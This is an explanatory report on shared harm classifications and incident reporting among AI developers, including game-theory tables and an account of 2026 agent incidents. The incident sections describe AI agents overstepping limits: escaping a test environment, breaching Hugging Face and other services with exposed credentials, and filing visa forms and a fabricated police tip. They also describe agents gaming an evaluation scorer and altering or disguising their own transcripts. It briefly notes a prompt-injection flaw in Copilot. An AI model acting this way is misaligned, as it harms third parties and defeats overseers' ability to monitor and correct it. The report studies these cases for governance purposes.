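# Shared harm classifications and safety coordination between AI developers

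## What a shared harm classification is, and why developers might need one

A harm classification, or harm taxonomy, is a fixed set of categories for sorting the harms that an AI system causes or could cause. The categories might include injury to health and financial loss. When organisations share a classification, readers can compare their cases and count them together. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly don't share one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors largely decide for themselves which dangers to name, which events to record and how much to publish.

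The question grew more pressing in 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by operating software on their own) broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems. In July, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the think tank GovAI, the public learned of such events only from independent research and from disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws by then. Reformers now want common categories for what goes wrong, and institutions that no single developer controls to collect reports and share the lessons.

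### From flaw to harm

A pharmacy chain might put a chatbot on its website whose underlying model sometimes invents a dose when it has no reliable figure. This is a common kind of failure called hallucination, the confident output of false information. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) included it in a list of malfunctions for a workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency.

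The model's tendency to invent doses is a flaw, meaning a reproducible weakness, whether or not it has hurt anyone. Once parents can ask the chatbot about children's medicine, there is also a hazard, a condition that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. A near miss occurs if the chatbot tells a father to give a dose four times too high, but he checks the packet and stops. If he doesn't check and his child ends up in hospital, that is an incident, an event in which an AI system contributed to actual harm.

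Not everyone defines an incident this way. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents, so it would include both fathers' cases. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, requires actual harm and would include only the second.

A classification needs to describe the harm itself along several dimensions. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* lists type, severity, geographic scale and reversibility among them, and separates tangible harms from those that are hard to measure. The child's injury is tangible and a hospital can record it, while the parents' distress is also real but has no agreed unit of measurement.

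A taxonomy then has to sort the case, either by its cause or by the harm that resulted. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds both kinds of taxonomy in use. A taxonomy of causes would file the pharmacy case under hallucination, next to a chatbot that invents court rulings. A taxonomy of harms would file it under injury to health, next to a faulty diagnostic tool. An engineer looking for something to fix wants cases grouped by cause, and a health ministry probably wants them grouped by harm.

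### What developers already publish

Each frontier developer independently publishes several kinds of documents. A safety framework states which capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what safeguards each level requires. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Threat reports describe how people have misused the company's models, and incident posts describe particular events. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one such disclosure from October 2026. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them.

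Outsiders could not have produced material this detailed, but its coverage is incomplete. Developers keep detailed logs of their own systems' failures, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes that data as siloed and lacking breadth across the industry. Automated monitoring can also miss incidents within a developer's own systems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Publication also remains largely voluntary. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models with the companies' consent, and the UK Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents.

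### Sharing, reporting and response

"Telling others about a safety problem" covers activities with quite different rules. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates them most clearly. The Forum is a non-profit funded by frontier developers, and its six member companies have voluntarily agreed to exchange safety information.

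| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing | After an event, within a set period | In real time, once someone identifies the event |
| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Participants | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

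In the pharmacy case, the model's developer shares information when it tells rivals which questions lead the model to invent doses. It reports when it notifies a health authority about the child in hospital. Responding means taking the chatbot offline, warning customers who received bad advice and tracing the cause. A company can do one of these well and the others badly, and an authority that receives reports may have no staff who can act on them.

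The Forum worries that under badly drawn rules, telling a competitor about a weakness would also create a duty to notify a regulator, so companies would tell competitors less. It would therefore leave most near misses to voluntary sharing and reserve formal reports for events above a defined threshold. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses. Part of this dispute is factual, since it depends on how many near misses companies disclose when no law requires it. Anthropic's visa disclosure is one data point, from a company that chose to disclose.

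### Why silence can pay

A small calculation with hypothetical numbers shows why developers might share too little even if sharing would benefit all of them.

Suppose six developers each have one safety finding to write up. The author of a report loses 10 units through staff time, embarrassment and legal exposure, while each of the five rivals gains 4 units because it can now fix the same weakness. The rivals' total gain of 20 is more than the author's loss, but the author gets none of it. If all six report, each loses 10 and gains 20, which leaves it 10 units better off than if none did. But whatever the other five do, any single developer saves 10 units by not reporting, so all six keep quiet.

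Economists call this a free-rider problem, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) identifies it as one likely obstacle to cooperation among frontier developers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that companies that would like to cooperate may be unable to make a promise that the others believe.

As Hoefer points out, a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Other developers need these details, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use them against the company, so the legal risk of sharing them deserves some weight.

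Three changes to the rules alter the sums for a developer deciding what to do:

| Rule | Situation | Net result if it reports | Net result if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No rival reports | −10 | 0 |
| None | Five rivals report | 10 | 20 |
| Reciprocity: only contributors receive reports | Five rivals report | 10 | 0 |
| Confidentiality: a report costs 4 instead of 10 | Five rivals report | 16 | 20 |
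| Legal duty: silence carries an expected penalty of 15 | Five rivals report | 10 | 5 |

Reciprocity makes sharing the better choice if enough firms take part. With two other contributors, a member gives up 10 to receive reports worth 8. With three, it receives reports worth 12, so someone has to recruit at least four firms at the start. The rule also depends on members being able to tell when one of them withholds a finding. A developer could share its dull findings but not an embarrassing one, and the others might never know it existed.

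Confidentiality alone doesn't give a firm enough reason to report, since staying silent still leaves it 4 units better off. But it does make a reciprocal exchange easier to start, because three firms are now enough, with each giving up 4 units and receiving 8. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls anonymising and aggregating incident data "an eminently solvable engineering problem". That seems optimistic for a group of six, whose members may recognise one another's systems from the technical details.

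The effect of a legal duty to report depends on the chance of discovery. A fine of 60 with a one-in-four chance of discovery gives the expected penalty of 15 in the table, which makes reporting the better choice. If the chance is one in ten, the expected penalty drops to 6 and staying silent is again the better choice. In November 2026, the Australian government announced plans to require rapid notification of incidents, with "significant penalties" for breaches of its new rules. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's note, observes that the announcement does not include limits on how authorities may use what companies disclose.

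That omission could matter a good deal. Wei and Heim examined reporting systems in nine safety-critical US industries and concluded that learning from failures and punishing them often call for opposite designs. Systems that attempt both are rare. If lawyers trim each compulsory report until it gives a rival only 1 unit of benefit, every developer loses 10 units, gains 5 and would have been better off if no one had reported. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* offers a more favorable view of compulsion, though it covers insurance rather than reporting. It suggests that a mandate could raise the firms' own profits if it prevented a disaster that destroyed public trust in AI.

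The same arithmetic applies to a fully candid report that rivals cannot interpret. Suppose each developer uses its own labels, and each rival's staff spend 3 units of effort working out whether the failure matches anything in their own logs. The report is then worth 1 to each rival instead of 4. Five rivals gain 5 in total while the author loses 10, and neither reciprocity nor a legal duty can make the group better off. So the arguments for common categories and common institutions depend on each other. Common categories make a report more valuable to its readers, while common institutions change what the author loses by reporting or staying silent.

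The calculation also leaves out everyone who is not a developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties. Companies therefore have too little reason to invest in preventing them. Including third parties in the calculation would raise the estimated value of reports to society, but it would not make any developer more willing to write one.

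### What pooled records could add

Comparable records would let investigators see patterns that no single company can see. Hoefer expects these records to show which control failures recur, which safeguards catch those failures, and which alarming test results rarely lead to harm. Sidhu and colleagues likewise argue that analysis across many incidents requires a common taxonomy and reporting system.

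Aviation suggests what good coverage might look like. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which estimated that 91% of them reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7%. The example shows that many separate channels can feed one record, but the 91% figure doesn't predict coverage for AI, because a wildlife strike is much easier to recognise than a misbehaving model.

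*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes an institution to do this for AI, modelled on the information sharing and analysis centres through which companies pool security warnings. It would combine an incident taxonomy, near-miss reporting and anonymised exchange, with tiered access and perhaps membership fees. Government work is at an earlier stage. More than 400 people attended NIST's workshop in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of that November, still places information sharing and the division of responsibilities among its areas for future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term US agencies now use for advanced AI.)

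### The case against

A common scheme can fix its categories too early. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy based on AI methods, drawn up before the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other". In 2026, a gap appeared within months. In May, Raunak and Cihon proposed two kinds of incident, attacks on AI systems and harm that results from their misuse or malfunction. By October, NIST and two US security agencies had defined a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside is affected. Hoefer reads the visa applications as a case of this kind. They fit the May scheme poorly because nobody attacked the model and the harm is hard to identify.

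Waiting to agree on a classification also has drawbacks. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) argue that countries should align their reporting before they build separate systems, because aligning them later would be costly and inefficient. Regular revision is the obvious compromise, but each revision makes it harder to compare new counts with old ones.

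Common categories also lose local detail. "Injury to health" would cover both the pharmacy case and the case of a user who was encouraged to harm himself by a flattering chatbot, though the remedies have almost nothing in common. Free-text descriptions preserve the difference but are harder to count. Sidhu and colleagues do not conclude that everyone needs a single taxonomy, since one database can hold several, each used to answer different questions. Conflicting definitions of an incident do cause friction, because they determine who must report what. On that view, the case for uniformity is much stronger for definitions than for categories.

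Coordination between developers also raises competition law concerns. Companies that meet to discuss dangerous capabilities can easily discuss release dates too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that a company that delays a model for more tests risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. An agreement to delay together would therefore benefit the companies commercially, whether or not it improved safety. To address this problem, the Frontier Model Forum built its exchange around antitrust compliance. Narrow rules on what members may share and how they may use it reduce the risk, but they also keep outsiders from checking what members discuss.

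Finally, the largest firms may end up writing the rules. The Forum recommends precise definitions of reportable incidents, drafted with input from the companies that will have to report, and deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis. Both requests are reasonable, but they would also lighten its members' obligations. Other hosts have their own interests. Insurers could pool incident data, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* concedes that they have historically withheld data when it might give them a pricing advantage. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. That would take the decision away from the companies, but a developer's lawyers have more reason to fear sending a candid report to a regulator than to a competitor.

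## How developers disclosed the agent incidents of 2026

Hugging Face, the victim of the July breach, gave the first public account of it. On 16 July, the company announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend, and that its staff had caught the intrusion earlier that week. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Staff had found no tampering with the public models on the site, but they were still checking whether the breach affected customers' or partners' data. Hugging Face had informed law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens.

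It did not know whose agents these were. It considered whether the attacker had bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or was running an open-weight model (one anyone can download) without restrictions. Both explanations assumed a malicious outsider, but the agents came from OpenAI, which had been measuring its own models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. The agents had left the test environment.

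Hugging Face reconstructed the attack within hours from a log of more than 17,000 actions. It first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack code. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines. The log showed in detail what had happened, but Hugging Face needed the developer's records to learn who was responsible and why.

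### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had exposed its data. The technical report OpenAI published in August describes how the company connected the breach to its own models. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day that its models were probably involved, and announced this on 21 July.

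By then, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. For several days, investigators had reason to look for a criminal when they should have been talking to another company's test team.

OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" in its announcement, and said that the agents had been trying to pass ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. It also credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. This is accurate for the alert of 19 July, but Hugging Face had published its own account three days earlier. The announcement did not mention any earlier warnings.

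OpenAI corrected and extended the account as it learned more. On 28 July, it said the "pre-release" model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face published a technical post-mortem in late July, with contributions from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, a co-writer of the post-mortem, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

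### The warnings before July

OpenAI's timeline begins on 12 May, two months before the breach. During a training run, an agent left a note in an internal software service asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the service worked as a message board. By 26 May, agents had obtained internet access that OpenAI had not meant them to have. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time.

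On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the service and took it offline. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They closed the weaknesses they knew about, and on 6 July OpenAI reported one of them to JFrog, the company that makes the software. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

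Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says this was because the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. It says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it is still reviewing how this happened.

Security staff knew how to handle the software flaw, and they identified the vendor and told it within days. The agents' behaviour was a hazard, but the people who saw it in May did not get the information to those who needed it in July. OpenAI's own incident leaders had not received it, so an industry exchange probably would not have either. A shared institution can pass on a warning only after someone inside the company has recognised it as one.

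OpenAI also had an early reason to speak to Hugging Face directly. Its agents had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials on 13 May and again on 26 May. OpenAI has found no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the July breach, but Hugging Face would presumably want to know that a developer's agents were logging in with its users' credentials, even if no harm resulted.

### What the August reports added

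OpenAI first described the message board publicly on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference. It released its technical report three weeks later, on the same day that METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published their own analysis. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the analysis is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

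METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) established the scale of the event. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

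It also changed the explanation of why the attack happened. In July, OpenAI had said that the agents wanted the test's solutions. METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the right answers themselves. Their transcripts show that they wrongly assumed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. The attack grew out of a search for ways to fool that scorer, and METR judged that learning how it worked was a stronger motive than stealing answers. In its August summary, OpenAI still calls looking up solutions a primary driver. But it agrees that many agents already had the correct answers and that the real scorer made no such check, which means the attack did nothing for their scores.

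Any shared record that classifies incidents by cause needs a way to revise the cause after the first entry. A clerk filing the case on 21 July would have put it under stolen test answers, but on 26 August the better label might have been tampering with an evaluation. The two problems require different repairs. Moving the answers somewhere safer would help with theft, but it wouldn't stop agents that already have the answers and are trying to deceive the scorer.

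Some of the August findings were directly useful to other developers. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may have no solution. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A competitor that runs similar tests could check them for impossible tasks straight away. OpenAI published the analysis 36 days after it first admitted its involvement, which seems fairly quick given the analysis's size, though it could have sent other developers a short private warning sooner.

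For the outside analysis, two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read a full copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. It allowed thirty unedited excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in METR's private report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

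METR's researchers knew that a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and they say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The transcripts were so long that the researchers also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

The most important restriction was probably the scope. OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the incidents in May, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's handling of the affair. METR and Redwood could therefore explain what the agents did, but nobody outside OpenAI has checked its account of why the warnings led to no action. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to verify it.

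### What Anthropic found in its old transcripts

Anthropic found most of its cases by reviewing transcripts of past tests. It began the review in July, starting with tests in which a model deliberately attacks a practice system. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported the first results, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April.

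Anthropic then widened the search to tests in which models were allowed to use the internet. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes the company's October post on the results. Anthropic had found no further incidents as severe as those it disclosed in the summer, so it looked for milder ones, in which a model had used real websites in ways nobody intended. These included the 20 visa applications.

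Another incident was a false report to the police. On 18 July, a model under test came across a website that asked for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model invented a sighting near the crime scene and submitted it through the site's form. A spam filter caught the message before any detective read it. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. In Anthropic's view, the model had "only been producing example content for the task" and was not trying to mislead anyone.

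The visa case is harder to date. Anthropic's post did not identify the agency that received the forms, and the State Department supplied the numbers separately. According to PJ Media, the model submitted 19 forms in August 2025 and one in May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* places them all in 2026, with one in May and 19 in August, and Hoefer also puts May before August. The 2026 dates look more likely because two accounts agree on the order, but a database editor working from press reports could easily record the incident a year too early. A dated entry from Anthropic or the department would settle the date.

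Anthropic and the White House's AI task force also described the event differently. Anthropic said that its models' actions had minimal impact in the real world. The task force responded by demanding immediate disclosure of such incidents, which it called unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems. "Fraudulent" normally implies an intention to deceive, which Anthropic specifically denied in the police case. A classification that recorded impact and intent separately would at least show where the two sides disagree. Although it described the impact as minimal, Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

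Companies' internal severity labels are no easier to compare. Hoodline's *San Diego Upstart Races to Rein in Rogue AI After Meta Meltdown* (2026) lists a "Sev 1" incident at Meta in mid-March among several mishaps with agents. The label shows that Meta rated the event on a severity scale, but an outsider can't tell from it whether the incident was worse than the false police tip, or whether OpenAI would have given its May sightings the same rating.

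### Most of the delay came before discovery

Hoefer argues that the police case involves at least three separate time periods, which a single "time to disclosure" figure would combine. The table lists each of the main dates separately for four events. The Hugging Face breach appears twice because the victim and the developer each had their own dates.

| Event | Date (2026) | Discovery | Notice to the affected party | Public disclosure | Days from event to disclosure |
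|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, as the victim disclosed it | 11–13 July | Week of 13 July | Its own systems | 16 July | 5 |
| Hugging Face breach, as OpenAI disclosed it | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 |
| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | By 9 October | 83 |
| Anthropic: first visa form | May | Review begun in July | 8 October | By 9 October | 131–161 |
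| Anthropic: 19 further visa forms | August | Same review | 8 October | By 9 October | 39–69 |

If PJ Media's date of August 2025 is right, the last figure rises to more than 400 days.

OpenAI took nine days to realise that its own agents were responsible and told the public a day later. Anthropic learned of the police tip after 72 days and disclosed it 11 days later. The Philadelphia police complained about the delay in both detection and reporting, but detection took much longer. A rule requiring companies to report within a day of discovery would have made almost no difference to OpenAI's disclosure and would have brought Anthropic's forward by about ten days, while better monitoring could have saved far more time.

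If a deadline runs from discovery, a company has some control over when it starts. Anthropic found the visa forms when it decided to look for such cases, and it could have looked earlier. At OpenAI, one team saw unauthorised internet access in late May, but the responsible leaders learned its significance only after the breach. OpenAI's deadline for the earlier events would run from May if discovery means that any employee has seen the behaviour, but from July if it means that a responsible manager has understood it. The second definition gives more time to a company with poor internal communication. Any rule that sets such a deadline needs to define discovery.

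### Manifold's count of 59 incidents

A larger count suggests that long delays are common. Manifold Security, a start-up in San Diego, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which an agent took harmful actions that its operator did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger held 59 entries on 30 October, covering events from July 2025 to September 2026. The incidents range from agents escaping test environments to software supply-chain attacks.

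Manifold found that the median time from the agent's first action in an incident to the company's disclosure was 70 days. Companies gave a full root cause for only 24% of the 59 incidents (about 14) and the exact model and version for only 12% (about seven). Manifold also found that companies had not fully revealed 92% of the "core details" of the agents' setups, which include the model and version, standing instructions and reasoning settings.

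Manifold sells software that tracks what AI agents do inside a company's systems and warns its security staff. In March it announced $8 million in early funding. Its business benefits when developers look slow and secretive. This is no reason to think the figures are wrong, but Manifold had to decide what counts as a harmful action and when a root cause is complete, and a different reader might judge differently.

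The median also depends heavily on which action counts as the first. For the Hugging Face breach, three starting points are defensible. OpenAI disclosed the breach ten days after the agents broke in, 13 days after they reached the internet, and 70 days after the note of 12 May, where its timeline starts. The 70-day delay equals the ledger's median by coincidence.

A ledger of public incidents also leaves out those that companies have kept quiet. With 59 entries, the median is the 30th-shortest delay. If companies had concealed another 20 incidents, the median of all 79 would be the 40th-shortest delay, which is probably longer than 70 days. With 60 concealed incidents, more than half would have no disclosure date. Recent incidents cause a similar problem, since one from September could enter the October count only if someone disclosed it within two months. Both effects make companies look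 faster than they are. But serious incidents may be more likely to become public, and complicated ones take longer to investigate, so the typical small mishap might need much less time.

IT Brew asked practitioners about the figures. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, thought 70 days was far too long, though he accepted that the right interval depends on the kind of incident and how long the company needs to fix the flaw. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, suggested borrowing from the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, whose entries follow a common form. He would often tell the software's users before the public. OpenAI followed roughly that order with Hugging Face and JFrog, but a catalogue of software flaws has no obvious place for incidents such as agents inventing a murder sighting.

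### What companies tell their investors

Securities law gives some companies another reason to disclose. Firms with shares on US markets must describe significant risks to investors in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 such filings from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mentioned a risk from AI rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024.

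Legal and competitive risks came up most often. Companies also paid growing attention to risks for society, including cyberattacks and fraud, but many of their statements were generic or gave little detail about what they were doing to reduce the danger. A warning that AI "may produce errors" would count as a mention, even though it doesn't disclose whether the company's systems have already produced any. Counting mentions cannot show whether the increase reflects more incidents, wider use of AI or lawyers copying one another's wording.

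These filings may become more relevant to frontier developers. Anthropic filed papers for a public share offering in October 2026, so its lawyers now have to consider which incidents an investor would want to know about. But investors and safety engineers need different information. The false police tip probably made no difference to Anthropic's finances, so a filing could properly leave it out. Another developer would still want to know that a model with access to a web form might submit invented evidence.

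### What an investigator would need

The best guide to what companies should disclose about such incidents is *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). It draws on the way aviation investigators trace accidents through a chain of causes, and it describes three kinds of cause. System factors come from how the developer built and trained the agent. Contextual factors come from the agent's task, its tools and the information available to it. Cognitive errors are observable failures in what the agent noticed, understood, chose or carried out, and the term does not imply that an agent thinks as a person does.

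The visa form case could involve all three. The practice form's failure to load and the model's access to the live internet were contextual factors. Submitting the real form instead looks like an error in decision-making. Training may have contributed too, if it rewarded the model for finishing tasks by any route, but to confirm that, an investigator would need information about the training as well as the log of that session.

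Ezell and colleagues therefore ask for activity logs, documentation of the system, and details of the tools. They distinguish between what belongs in every incident report and what a company should keep in case an investigator asks for it. The more sensitive material, such as complete logs and training details, mostly falls into the second group. Against that list, the Hugging Face disclosures did well in some places and poorly in others:

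| Information | What every incident report should contain | What the public received about the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | A detailed timeline, counts and selected excerpts |
| Model | Exact model and version | GPT-5.6 Sol by name, the main model only by description |
| System | Links to public documentation and the settings of the run | An account of reduced safeguards and training problems, with some figures removed |
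| Tools | Name, version and the actions each tool allows | The software service, its maker and how the agents misused it |

For serious cases, Ezell and colleagues also want investigators to have secure access to the system itself, perhaps on the developer's premises. METR and Redwood got some of this access. They could read unedited reasoning on site, run experiments and return with more questions. Investigators usually get much less. In 2025, researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues note that the public notices did not include the logs, reasoning or records of changes that would explain why the assistant complied.

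The clearest gap in the Hugging Face record is the identity of the main model. OpenAI called it a "pre-release model" in July. In August, OpenAI used the names "Internal Model 1" in its summary and "the internal-only research model" in its technical report, while METR wrote of a "highly-persistent internal model". A careful reader can infer that these are almost certainly the same system, but a database could not match the names without help. If the model or a closely related one appeared in another incident, outsiders might never connect the two incidents. A permanent reference code would identify the model without revealing its design, which OpenAI had reasons to keep secret.

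Evidence can also be deleted before investigators look for it. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered to store nothing for some customers. Anthropic could trace the false police tip after 72 days because it still had the transcripts of its own tests. If a customer's agent had sent the same message under the default policy, the log could have been deleted six weeks earlier. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where agents do riskier work, such as spending money, while recognising the harm to privacy.

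Even a complete log may not be accurate. An agent's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its decision, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge. In the Hugging Face case, METR also found that agents had researched ways to alter their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained places where an agent had disguised one command as another. All the examples it saw were small, but METR was relying on the same transcripts to reconstruct the attack, so it had to treat some of its main evidence as possibly forged. In voluntary guidance from October, which Hoefer describes, US agencies ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs. In a case like this one, those logs would be useful only if they were stored on a system that the agents under test could not reach.

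## Attempts at one classification of AI risks

Researchers have proposed common categories for AI risks for years, and the number of proposals has grown. *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, a list kept by the US research institute Ai2, has 26 entries. Khan and Prithula (2025) criticised the lack of an agreed list of harms and proposed their own in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, with more than 66 types in eleven categories. They say it covers every harm in a public repository of over 1,500 incidents. That coverage is good, but it gives other organisations no particular reason to adopt the taxonomy.

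A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collected existing taxonomies of AI risks and built a scheme for classifying the risks in them.

### How the MIT group built its repository

For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched an academic index and seven preprint servers in April 2024 for documents that proposed a general classification of AI risks. They excluded schemes for a single sector, country or kind of risk, and anything not in English. The search and later consultations produced 17,288 articles. Software used the reviewers' decisions to choose which articles to show them next, and they stopped after 7,945, when the rest seemed unlikely to include anything relevant. They read 91 in full and kept 43.

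One person then copied each risk in its original wording, and another assigned it to a category. To create the categories, the group started with a published taxonomy, tried it on a sample of risks, changed it where risks didn't fit, and repeated this until it needed no more changes. The group ended up with two taxonomies, one for causes and one for hazards and harms, because the documents contained both kinds of category and neither kind fit within the other.

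The causal taxonomy is based on a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and the domain taxonomy is based on DeepMind's 2022 scheme for language models. Many risks did not fit the six areas in DeepMind's scheme, especially failures of AI systems, attacks on them, and competition between developers. The group added a seventh domain and several subdomains to cover them.

The repository held 1,612 risks from 65 documents in the spring of 2025. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) added nine documents that December. The March 2026 version, published in *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), has 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

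The repository's 1,725 categories overlap heavily, so they do not represent 1,725 different ways AI can go wrong. Each document contributes its own categories, about 23 on average. In the 65-document edition, 59% of the documents covered leaks or inferences of private information, and the repository counts each version separately. The total has more than doubled since August 2024 because the group found more documents to include, so the increase is weak evidence about whether AI has become more dangerous.

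### The causal questions and the seven domains

Coders answer three questions about the cause of each risk. The first, entity, is whether a human's or an AI system's decision or action caused it. The second, intent, is whether the result was an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. The third, timing, is whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Each question also has an "other" option for risks that are unclear or fit both answers.

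Slattery and colleagues attributed 41% of the risks in the literature to AI and 39% to humans. They coded 35% as unintentional and 34% as intentional, and placed 62% after deployment and 13% before it.

The domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains:

| Domain | Examples of what it covers | Share of risks in the 65-document edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair treatment, abusive content | 15% |
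| 2. Privacy and security | Leaked personal data, attacks on AI systems | 12% |
| 3. Misinformation | False answers, loss of shared facts | 4% |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Fraud, cyberattacks, weapons | 16% |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance, loss of autonomy | 7% |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Job losses, concentrated power, energy use | 19% |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | Conflicting goals, unreliability, interacting agents | 26% |

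No document covered all 24 subdomains, and the average was eight. This supports having a common list, since anyone who relied on a single taxonomy would probably miss most of the subjects that worry other researchers. Only 5% of the documents discussed risks from interactions between several AI agents, and those risks became much less theoretical in July 2026.

The repository is a weaker guide to what developers think, because most of its documents came from universities. Slattery and colleagues noted that the most influential AI companies were nearly absent, apart from Google DeepMind, which contributed several documents and led one with co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic. The database also does not record how likely a risk is or how much damage it would do, so a company could find every item on its own list in the MIT scheme and still not know which to deal with first.

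### A taxonomy made for testing

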